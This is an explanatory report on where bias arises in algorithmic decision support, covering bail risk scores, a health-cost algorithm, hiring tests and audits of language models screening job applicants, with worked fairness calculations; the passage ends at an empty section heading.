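# Where bias arises in human-AI decision support and where to correct it

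## What decision-support systems do and what counts as bias

In a decision-support system, a statistical model gives a score or recommendation to a decision-maker, the person with authority over the case. For example, judges setting bail see a risk score, loan officers see a predicted chance of default, and clinicians see an estimate of how likely a patient is to self-harm. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

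The prediction of reoffending dates to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the last century, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body of computing researchers. The software is often simple. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed risk assessment in criminal courts and could identify only one tool in use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others use older statistical methods, and some are essentially weighted checklists.

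A disparity is a difference in the decisions that groups receive, whatever its cause. It may come from the model, the person using it, or the way each responds to the other. All three sources can be present in a single bail case.

### A bail case from start to finish

From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers in Kentucky scored defendants with a twelve-question checklist. The defendant below is fictional, but the points and procedure are Kentucky's, as described in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for general readers.

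Years before the arrest, Kentucky's pretrial agency built the checklist by fitting a regression to the state's court data, to find which facts about earlier defendants went with pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Those records can already contain a group difference, because arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

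Arrest is therefore a proxy label, a recorded outcome used to train a model in place of the outcome that matters, which here is crime. Medicine also uses proxy labels, such as spending in place of need. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that rearrests for violent offences are too rare to train on easily, even though courts most want to predict violence.

The records are also incomplete. Outcomes exist only for defendants whom an earlier judge released, since a person in jail cannot miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds it wherever past decisions screened people in or out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data makes predictions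 that hold only for the kind of person a human had already selected, a narrower group than the model's users may suppose. The direction in which this distorts a group's scores is not obvious. For example, if earlier judges released only the safest Black defendants, the data will make Black defendants as a whole look safer than they are. Researchers have methods for handling the missing outcomes, but all of them require assumptions.

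Next the builders choose which facts to include, and adding facts can make predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, they reason, because under heavy policing it takes fewer offences to build up the same record. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrest will give that person the higher score, because the neighbourhood is still heavily policed. Their rule is to leave a feature out when, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy (here, arrest) in one direction and with the true outcome (offending) in the other. Nobody observes the true outcome, so they had to simulate offending when they tried the rule on 25,918 felony cases from one US county.

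A man arrested for a misdemeanour while another case against him is pending gets 7 points. An earlier misdemeanour conviction adds 2, a missed court date adds 2, and having lived in the area for less than a year adds 2 more. His total is 13, the top of the "moderate" band. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would make him "high" risk, so he would change bands if he worked for cash and could not document it. Groups that differ in how many members have steady tenancies or payslips will differ in their scores, even if their members would turn up in court equally often.

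Someone has to choose the cutoff that turns a score into a recommendation. A Kentucky law of June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands, about 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in 32% of cases. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to set the cutoff below 4 points to match existing practice, but it set it below 14. When two groups cluster at different parts of the scale, moving the cutoff changes the disparity in their recommendations even though everyone's score stays the same.

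Within a day of the booking, an officer telephones a judge, describes the case and gives the risk band but not the points. The judge decides in a few minutes, and can override the recommendation by saying something as brief as "flight risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish two things that reach the judge but not the model: relevant information outside the recorded data, such as an expression of remorse, and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Either can differ by group.

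The judge may also rely on the score too much, or unevenly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, separates errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Selective adherence is following a recommendation more readily when it fits what the decision-maker already believes about a group. A judge might accept a "high risk" score for a Black defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for a white one. This judge could add a disparity even while following the model no more often than colleagues do.

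Finally, the court may record an outcome. If the man is released and misses his hearing, the judge's mistake is visible, but if he is jailed when he would have appeared, nobody finds out. McKay notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness. Whatever the court records can then become training data for the next model.

### From no model to a binding rule

Albright sets out four arrangements, in order of reliance on the algorithm:

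1. The decision-maker gets no algorithmic information.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction, such as "moderate risk".
3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation, such as "no money bail".
4. A rule turns the algorithm's output directly into the outcome.

Only the middle two arrangements are decision support. For short, the first arrangement is "human alone", the last is "model alone", and a decision in either of the middle two is "assisted".

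A prediction ranks people by risk, while a recommendation also includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The same ranking is therefore compatible with many different recommendations. People tend to call both "the algorithm", but adding a recommendation can change decisions. Kentucky's judges already had the risk scores before they received recommendations, and Albright estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

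Evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when used as advice, for instance because judges ignore it. Likewise, a study of the model alone cannot establish what disparities will appear in an assisted judge's decisions.

### When a disparity is bias

Some disparities between groups have an innocent explanation at the point of decision. A disparity is unwarranted when decisions differ between groups whose members do not differ in the outcome the decision is meant to track. An example is judges treating white and Black defendants differently when both would behave the same way if released. Bias, in this report, is any systematic tendency of the model, the person or their interaction that produces an unwarranted disparity, whether or not anyone bears ill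 will. Automation bias counts as bias in this sense only if it affects groups unequally.

Researchers measure fairness in several ways, and the same court can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants from each of two groups. In group 1, 80 would comply if released and 20 would not, and the judge releases 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. In group 2, 60 would comply and 40 would not, and the judge releases 51 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. Thirty people in group 1 and 55 in group 2 have a pending case. In both groups, the judge releases everyone without a pending case and 40% of those with one.

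In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means release, *A* is the group, *L* is a feature that may legitimately affect the decision, and *Y* = 1 means the person would commit misconduct if free. The first three formulas follow *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023). The last comes from *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which calls it "disparate impact". In it, Δ₀ is the gap in release rates among people who would not commit misconduct, Δ₁ is the gap among those who would, and μ is the share of all defendants who would (60 of 200, or 0.3).

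| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1 \mid A=1) = P(D=1 \mid A=2)$ | 82% against 67%: fails by 15 points |
| Conditional parity | $P(D=1 \mid L=l, A=1) = P(D=1 \mid L=l, A=2)$ | No pending case, 100% in both groups; pending case, 40% in both: holds |
| Equal error rates | $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=2)$ for $y = 0, 1$ | 90% against 85% of those who would comply, 50% against 40% of those who would not: fails |
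| Unwarranted disparity | $\Delta = (1-\mu)\Delta_0 + \mu\Delta_1$ | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 points |

Of the 15-point gap in release rates, 6.5 points are unwarranted. The rest arises because more people in group 2 would break the terms of release. If the judge instead treated both groups alike, releasing 90% of those who would comply and 50% of those who would not, the release rates would be 82% and 74%. This 8-point disparity would exist without any bias in the decisions, so a disparity alone is weak evidence of bias. In New York City, Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 percentage points between the release rates of white and Black defendants. Their most conservative estimate of the unwarranted part was 4.2 points.

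Comparing defendants with similar criminal histories, the obvious correction, can mislead in the opposite direction. The judge in the example passes this test because people with the same pending-case status fare the same in both groups. But if police bring cases more readily against group 2, the unwarranted disparity arises through the pending cases, and adjusting for them hides it. When Arnold and colleagues added controls for criminal history and type of crime, their estimate for New York shrank by 0.7 points.

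Their measure takes the groups' actual rates of misconduct as given, although, as they stress, over-policing or discrimination in housing and jobs may have shaped those rates. It also depends on how misconduct is recorded. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that if offending leads to arrest more often in one group, a test that uses rearrest can give the wrong answer about offending. However, the measure applies equally to judges and to models. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* used it on an algorithm's release recommendations in New York and found an unwarranted disparity of 8 points, even though the training data did not include race.

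Except in unusual cases, such as when the groups have the same underlying rate of misconduct, no court can satisfy every measure at once. The judge in the earlier example releases 90% of people who would not commit misconduct and 50% of those who would, in both groups. Yet 12% of the people released in group 1 and 27% in group 2 go on to commit misconduct. Equalising those figures would make the error rates unequal. CCC points out that this conflict constrains decisions by unaided humans just as much.

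A fair model can still lead to unfair decisions. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to the whole system of prediction and decision, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. For example, a model might recommend release for 90% of the people in each group who would comply. If the judge overrides a tenth of those recommendations in group 1 and a fifth in group 2, the release rates for these people fall to 81% and 72%, so the decisions fail the equal-rates criterion that the model met. Conversely, a model that fails a fairness test may still leave people better off than the unaided decisions it replaced.

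### Which component would have to change?

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap narrows. Her colleague, whose model rates women as weaker job candidates, tries the same remedy without success. His labels were human ratings of the candidates, and more ratings of the same kind have the same fault. He chose the wrong correction point, the stage at which someone counters bias. That stage can be the training data, the model, the display, the decision, or a later review of outcomes.

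The main positions on bias in assisted decisions differ on which component would have to change for the disparity to disappear. Those who blame the model expect the gap to close if the same judge gets a better score. Those who blame the judge expect the gap to persist even with a better score, and to appear in courts that don't use scores. If the cause is the interaction between them, the model and the judge might each look even-handed when tested separately but still produce a disparity together, because the score changes which defendants get the benefit of the doubt. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a judge who has learned to discount inflated scores for one group is masking a fault in the model. If someone then corrects the model but the judge keeps discounting the scores, the decisions will favor that group.

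## The case that the model is the source

People who trace disparities to the model start with scale. A biased model affects everyone it scores and repeats its error in every similar case, whereas a biased recruiter affects only the applicants that recruiter reviews. The same people usually also argue that bias is easier to find and correct in a model than in a person.

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) supports the claim in the title by comparing two of his own studies. In the earlier one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The study took months of faxing résumés and setting up voicemail, and its result was an average across employers, which did not show that any particular firm was at fault.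 There was also no dependable way to change recruiters' minds, since implicit bias training seems to have a modest effect at best. The later study used statistical analysis of existing records to find racial bias in an algorithm that had affected roughly 100 million US patients, and the researchers soon had a prototype fix.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) give the legal version of the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. An investigator can change one feature of an applicant, run the model again and see whether the result changes. A recruiter asked whether that change would have affected their decision may lie or may not know. The investigator can also look up which outcome the builders told the model to predict, but can only guess at a recruiter's objective.

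All of this requires access, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make builders store the training data and every other component. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan's optimism also depends on "proper regulation", which he said did not exist. According to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), his position was still the orthodox one, though a growing camp wanted to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions.

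### When the label measures the wrong thing

The health algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-documented case of a proxy label causing bias. Health systems use this commercial model to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Researchers usually have to examine such products from outside, but this team had the model's objective, along with the inputs, scores and later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

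The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically puts forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrolment. It asks the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the top 5% of patients by score, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending,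 including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To gauge the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote the second figure, but the simulation selected patients using their actual illness, which no model has in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table shows whom each model placed in its top 3%.

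| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model better at predicting illness and somewhat worse at predicting spending.

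The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

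By the definition of unwarranted disparity, the scores are biased if the programme exists to help the sickest patients, and much less clearly so if it exists to cut spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable on its face, because saving money was part of the programme's purpose. But they argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises, so even a cost-conscious hospital would do better to predict avoidable costs. Doing so also raises the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores.

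Doctors could have corrected for the scores but made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a gap small enough to be chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%. So the model accounts for most of the pattern, although the doctors could have offset a good part of it without changing the scores.

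### Labels that record someone's judgement

Although cost is a poor measure of illness, it is still a measurement, whereas other labels only record what a person decided. In his talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) gave the example of a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built and then abandoned after it turned out to disadvantage women. Relying on news reports, he said that the tool predicted what human recruiters would do with a résumé rather than how well the applicant would do the job.

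Suppose recruiters interviewed 30 of every 100 qualified men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. If the résumés contain clues to gender, a model that predicts interviews perfectly will score the women a third lower on average. Tests on records held back from training will show high accuracy, because those records contain the same decisions.

Mullainathan's other example is baseball. The rules define the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires' calls systematically depart from it. If an engineer trains a model on past calls instead of on the rectangle, the model will reproduce the umpires' errors. Hiring has no equivalent rule, which makes this mistake harder to avoid.

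### Too few examples of a group

A model can also fail a group because the training data contain few of its members. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face-detection software that struggles with Black faces, probably because its builders trained it largely on white ones.

Most training procedures minimise the total error over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases come from group 1 and 100 from group 2. A change to the model would prevent 2 errors per 100 cases in group 1 but cause 10 per 100 in group 2. The change prevents 18 errors and causes 10, so the procedure makes it. With 500 cases in each group, the same change would prevent 10 errors and cause 50.

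The natural remedy here is to collect more data from the neglected group, as it was for Suresh and Guttag's smile detector. More data would not have helped the health algorithm, which already had thousands of Black patients in its data but used the wrong label for all of them. In courts, the selective labels problem can itself reduce the data on a group that judges jail more often.

### Inputs that stand in for race

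Race can still affect a model's scores when it is left out of the inputs. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address alone often predicts a person's race fairly accurately. Less obvious inputs can also stand in for race, as New York's bail data show.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* covers 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on details of the charge and the defendant's criminal history, excluding race, ethnicity and gender. They set the cutoff so that the model recommended release in 73% of cases, the same rate at which judges granted it. The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which the researchers inferred from the near-random assignment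 of cases to judges, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap. This is the roughly 8-point unwarranted disparity mentioned earlier. A simpler regression, resembling a widely used risk tool, still produced a gap of 6.7 points, so the model's complexity was not the problem.

The disparity was concentrated among defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested. The published estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have complied, the racial gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest fault was that the model treated risky white defendants more leniently than equally risky Black defendants. A fairness test limited to people who would have complied could miss this disparity.

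At the same overall release rate, this model alone would have produced a wider racial gap in release rates than the judges' 6.8 points. However, the researchers built the model for the study, and no judge saw its advice.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how the inputs produce such a gap. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, as most bail tools do, the difference in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential is

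$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k$$

where $\beta_k$ is the model's weight on input $k$, and $\Gamma_k$ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants who have the same misconduct potential. Take prior felony convictions. Suppose that Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have one than white defendants who pose the same risk, perhaps because of past policing and prosecution, and that a conviction adds 8 points to the predicted risk. This input alone then raises Black defendants' scores by 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points on average. These figures are invented, but the pattern is real. In New York, the researchers examined twelve common inputs and found that nearly all of them pushed Black defendants' scores up. The net effect was a predicted risk 2.5 percentage points higher than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

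The formula also shows why a predictive input can still cause bias. A felony conviction is associated with more misconduct, so $\beta_k$ is rightly positive. The bias comes from $\Gamma_k$, and deleting race from the data does not change $\Gamma_k$.

Removing race from a model's inputs sometimes makes bias harder to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that requires recommendation letters, which teachers write less favorably for minority students. A model with access to race could learn that these students later earn better grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. Without race, the model has to treat the same letter the same way for every applicant.

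### Audits of language models that screen applicants

The older models in these examples produce a score from a fixed list of inputs. Employers now also use large language models, which read a whole résumé and can give a recommendation in words. Auditors can test these language models much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. Each model had to play a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to give the candidate a phone interview.

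The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. An earlier field experiment found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large US firms. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

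These results support the claim that developers can change a model's bias quickly, although a gap in favour of Black applicants is also an unwarranted disparity. However, the contrast between generations rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also only infer that the reversal came from post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested the effect of post-training by comparing ten openly available models before and after it. They generated ten vacancies for each of 76 occupations, each with two candidates, and asked each model which candidate to invite to interview. They made eight versions of each vacancy by varying one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and ran each version twenty times, for a total of 121,600 decisions per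 model.

Post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to choose applicants over 45 relative to those under 35, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. In one model family with public intermediate versions, both changes came mainly from training on examples of good answers. A developer who checked only for race and gender bias could have judged such a model a success.

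The same study also found that the models agreed with one another much more often after post-training, and the share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of this added agreement is legitimate, since models that judge résumés better should agree more. But the share rejected by every model varied from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age bias. Human employers differ widely in how much they discriminate, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly can try another. If many firms rely on similar models, that applicant is less likely to be treated fairly elsewhere, even when the firms buy from different vendors.

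Both audits show what models do alone, with no recruiter to accept or override them. Their results also depend on how the audits are designed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the audit instrument influences results about as much as demographic bias does, which is a reason to be wary of any single figure of two or three points. Tests that change only a name can also miss disparities. The New York bail model had no access to names or race, so it would pass such a test perfectly, yet it had a disparity of 7.9 points. Kusner and Loftus warn that these experiments can underestimate discrimination because few of the ways race affects a record are as easy to alter as a name.

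According to Gao and colleagues, almost every Fortune 500 company uses Workday's screening software. They report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

### Is "the model" the right name for the source?

Each of these faults starts with a human choice. Recruiters chose whom to interview, police chose whom to arrest, and the makers of the health algorithm chose cost as their label. Kleinberg and colleagues, who are well-known defenders of algorithms, call the humans who build them the "Achilles' heel". They separate the "screener", which scores the applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from data. When people call a model biased, they usually mean the screener, but its bias comes from earlier decisions about which outcome, inputs and sample to use. Mullainathan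 similarly says in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about the human decisions already in place.

This account of where the bias began seems right, but it doesn't settle which component would have to change to remove the disparity, and that differs between cases. In the health example, a new label removed most of the excess illness in one group compared with another at the same score, without anyone first having to make doctors more trustworthy or clinics easier to reach. It is therefore reasonable to call the model the source of that disparity, even though people built the model and a wider inequality shaped its data.

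That repair worked because the hospital already had a better label in its records, which employers often lack. A firm could replace recruiters' choices with supervisors' ratings, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that race and gender bias affects those ratings too, and they exist only for people the firm hired. An engineer can force the model to recommend equal shares of each group, but Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who led a review of 19 vendors of hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. The labels available for bail decisions fall between those in the hospital and hiring cases, since a missed court date is a fairly direct record of what the defendant did, while a rearrest also depends on the police.

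Amazon dealt with the problem by scrapping the tool. Mullainathan objects that this left the original hiring process in place, with the same recruiters whose decisions had supplied the training labels. If those decisions were biased against women, scrapping the model would not have removed the disparity.

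## The case that the human decision-maker is the source

Recruiters and judges could treat groups differently long before they had a model to consult, and people who blame the decision-maker expect this to continue after engineers correct the model. A recruiter who receives even-handed recommendations still chooses whom to interview, and can disadvantage women by rejecting the model's recommendations slightly more often when the candidate is a woman.

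A recruiter who overrides recommendations out of prejudice is hard to catch because a prejudiced override can look just like a well-informed one. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, point out that a firm cannot tell whether a manager hired a low-scoring applicant because of bias or because of something the manager learned in the interview.

### Discrimination by New York's bail judges

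Arnold and colleagues estimated that at least 4.2 points of New York's 6.8-point gap in release rates were unwarranted. To do this, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges rotate through shifts, so which judge a defendant faces is close to random, and some judges release far more people than others. For each of 268 judges, the researchers compared the share of defendants released with the share of those released who then missed court or were rearrested. They extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, which implied that 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released.

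The rest is division. The table applies the method to the study's published averages.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released and complied, as a share of all defendants | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Would comply if everyone were released | 65.4% | 56.4% |
| **Release rate among those who would comply** | **86.1%** | **82.3%** |
| Released and committed misconduct, as a share of all defendants | 20.4% | 23.1% |
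| Would commit misconduct if everyone were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| **Release rate among those who would commit misconduct** | **59.0%** | **53.0%** |

About 61% of defendants would comply. Weighting the 3.8-point gap among them and the 6.0-point gap among the rest gives an average gap of 4.7 points (0.61 × 3.8 + 0.39 × 6.0). The published figure of 4.2 points also adjusts for when and where each court sat. Other ways of extending the trend give 5.4 points. The gap would disappear only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6%, far above the estimated level.

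About 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants, though to very different degrees. The disparity was smaller among lenient and newly appointed judges. Judges with a large disparity in the first half of their cases tended to have one in the second half too.

These judges typically saw a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so their decisions were not entirely unaided. The recommendation may have contributed to the average disparity, but the whole city used the same checklist, so it cannot by itself explain why judges with similar defendants differed so much.

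### Four routes by which a person's bias enters

A judge who dislikes Black defendants might release them only if their risk of misconduct is at most 40%, but release white defendants with a risk of up to 50%. A more accurate risk score wouldn't help, because the judge already knows the risks and holds the groups to different standards. Correcting this bias would require monitoring or restricting the judge's decisions.

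False beliefs can produce the same decisions as dislike. A judge who means to apply the 50% limit to everyone, but overestimates every Black defendant's risk by 10 points, will jail the same people. Accurate figures might change this judge's mind. Arnold and colleagues note that researchers generally cannot distinguish dislike from false beliefs using court records, which is a problem when the two need different corrections.

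Accurate generalisation, which economists call statistical discrimination, is another source of bias. A judge who knows little about a defendant may rely on the true average for the defendant's group. A Black defendant who would have turned up in court then stays in jail because of how other people behave. The disparity is unwarranted even though the judge's belief is correct, and the law forbids bail judges to use race in this way. The natural corrections are better information about individuals and rules against using group membership.

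The last way a decision-maker can introduce bias is by pursuing an aim other than the outcome the model predicts. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. An interviewer who favors fellow sailors may disadvantage groups that rarely sail, without disliking them or misjudging their ability. Predicting job performance more accurately doesn't determine whether such an aim is legitimate. Someone has to decide that, then either prohibit the aim or write it into the decision rule.

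Arnold and colleagues modelled judges' behaviour in New York to estimate how much each possible source of racial disparity contributed to release decisions. Among defendants whom judges only just released, the estimated misconduct rate was 65.1% for white defendants and 57.6% for Black defendants. Judges therefore seem to have tolerated more risk from white defendants, through dislike, false beliefs or both, although the difference is only just distinguishable from zero. Accurate generalisation also contributed, because Black defendants had a higher average risk of misconduct.

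In the same model, the "better information" remedy can widen the racial gap if it only partly improves what judges know, although perfect information would close it. Judges were worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones when the defendants were Black. This raised Black release rates, because unsure judges lean on the group's average risk, which was below the level at which they jailed people. When the researchers simulated ending the double standard by releasing more Black defendants, the 4.7-point disparity against them became a 4.2-point disparity in their favour. When the simulation also made judges as well informed about Black defendants as about white ones, the result was a 3.9-point disparity against Black defendants.

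### Judges' mistakes about risk

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked what would happen if a model made release decisions instead of New York's judges. They trained it on the records of released defendants to predict who would miss court, then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first. For jailed defendants, who had no chance to miss court, they estimated outcomes from released defendants with similar records. As a check, they had the model choose additional people to jail from among those lenient judges had released, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

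The model could cut "crime", which in the main analysis meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers could also reduce racial disparities while keeping most of the gains, but they had to constrain the model's release rates by race as well as rank defendants by risk.

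A judge might reasonably object that the model ignores what happens in the courtroom. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied a test to the same data that allows each judge to be more lenient toward some ages or races and to have any amount of information missing from the records. A judge fails only if these allowances cannot explain the decisions. For example, a judge would fail if, among young white defendants, those jailed in one risk band would have missed court less often, even on the highest plausible estimate, than those released in another.

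At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges failed the test, after a correction for running many tests. These judges treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. Without the correction, 48% failed, and for three-quarters of that larger group the clearest violation was in Black defendants' cases. That finding concerns accuracy. A judge who jails too many safe Black defendants and releases too many risky ones makes worse decisions about Black defendants, but not necessarily harsher ones.

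The study therefore supports the claim that some judges make systematic errors that no preference about age or race explains, a weaker claim than the 2018 simulation might suggest. Replacing those judges with a statistical rule brought no improvement, or made the worst-case outcome worse, across a wide middle range of assumptions about how harmful it is to jail someone unnecessarily. All of these estimates describe the system before New York overhauled its bail law in 2019.

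### Managers who overrode a hiring test

In hiring, the evidence comes from managers who could see an applicant's score and overrule it. Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. Workers hired after the firms adopted the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because training was expensive and the median worker left after 99 days.

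The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. They then compared 445 managers, controlling for location and for the size and ratings of each applicant pool. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose tenures were 6–7% shorter. If managers made exceptions mainly because they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. At locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, the gain from introducing the test was less than half as large.

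Exceptions brought no detectable improvement in output per hour where the firms recorded it, so managers do not appear to have been giving up loyalty to get faster workers. Yellow- and green-rated applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month stayed 12–14% longer than the red-rated people hired ahead of them.

The study's data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant declined, although the result held in pools with plenty of green applicants. More important here, the study uses "bias" to mean any departure from the firm's interests. The researchers did not measure whether exceptions disadvantaged women or minorities, so the study is good evidence that discretion cost these firms money, but it provides no evidence about disparities. They also warn against extending the result to skilled work, and cite research finding that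 expert reviewers of scientific proposals add useful information that CVs and other metrics miss.

### Limiting discretion

If overrides make decisions worse on average, an obvious remedy is to allow fewer of them. The strictest version is to make the recommendation binding. A firm could instead cap the number of exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel in which a cap is the best policy under some conditions. The firm could also restrict only the managers who make the most exceptions, or tie managers' pay to how their hires turn out.

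Arnold and colleagues simulated a policy that lets judges choose whom to release but not how many. Each judge gets release-rate quotas by race, set to remove that judge's estimated unwarranted disparity. Quotas for all judges nearly eliminated the average disparity, and quotas for only the worst fifth cut it by 36%. Quotas for all judges based on the raw gap in release rates overcorrected, leaving a small disparity against white defendants. The researchers set aside whether such quotas would be legal.

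Taking discretion from a biased person helps only if whatever replaces it is less biased. The New York bail model described earlier had an unwarranted disparity of 7.9 points, compared with 4.2 to 5.4 for the judges. Making the model binding would have roughly doubled the disparity on the lower estimate, even though most of the judges discriminated. The judges' bias is therefore not enough to justify limiting their discretion unless the model is corrected first.

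### When an apparent error serves another aim

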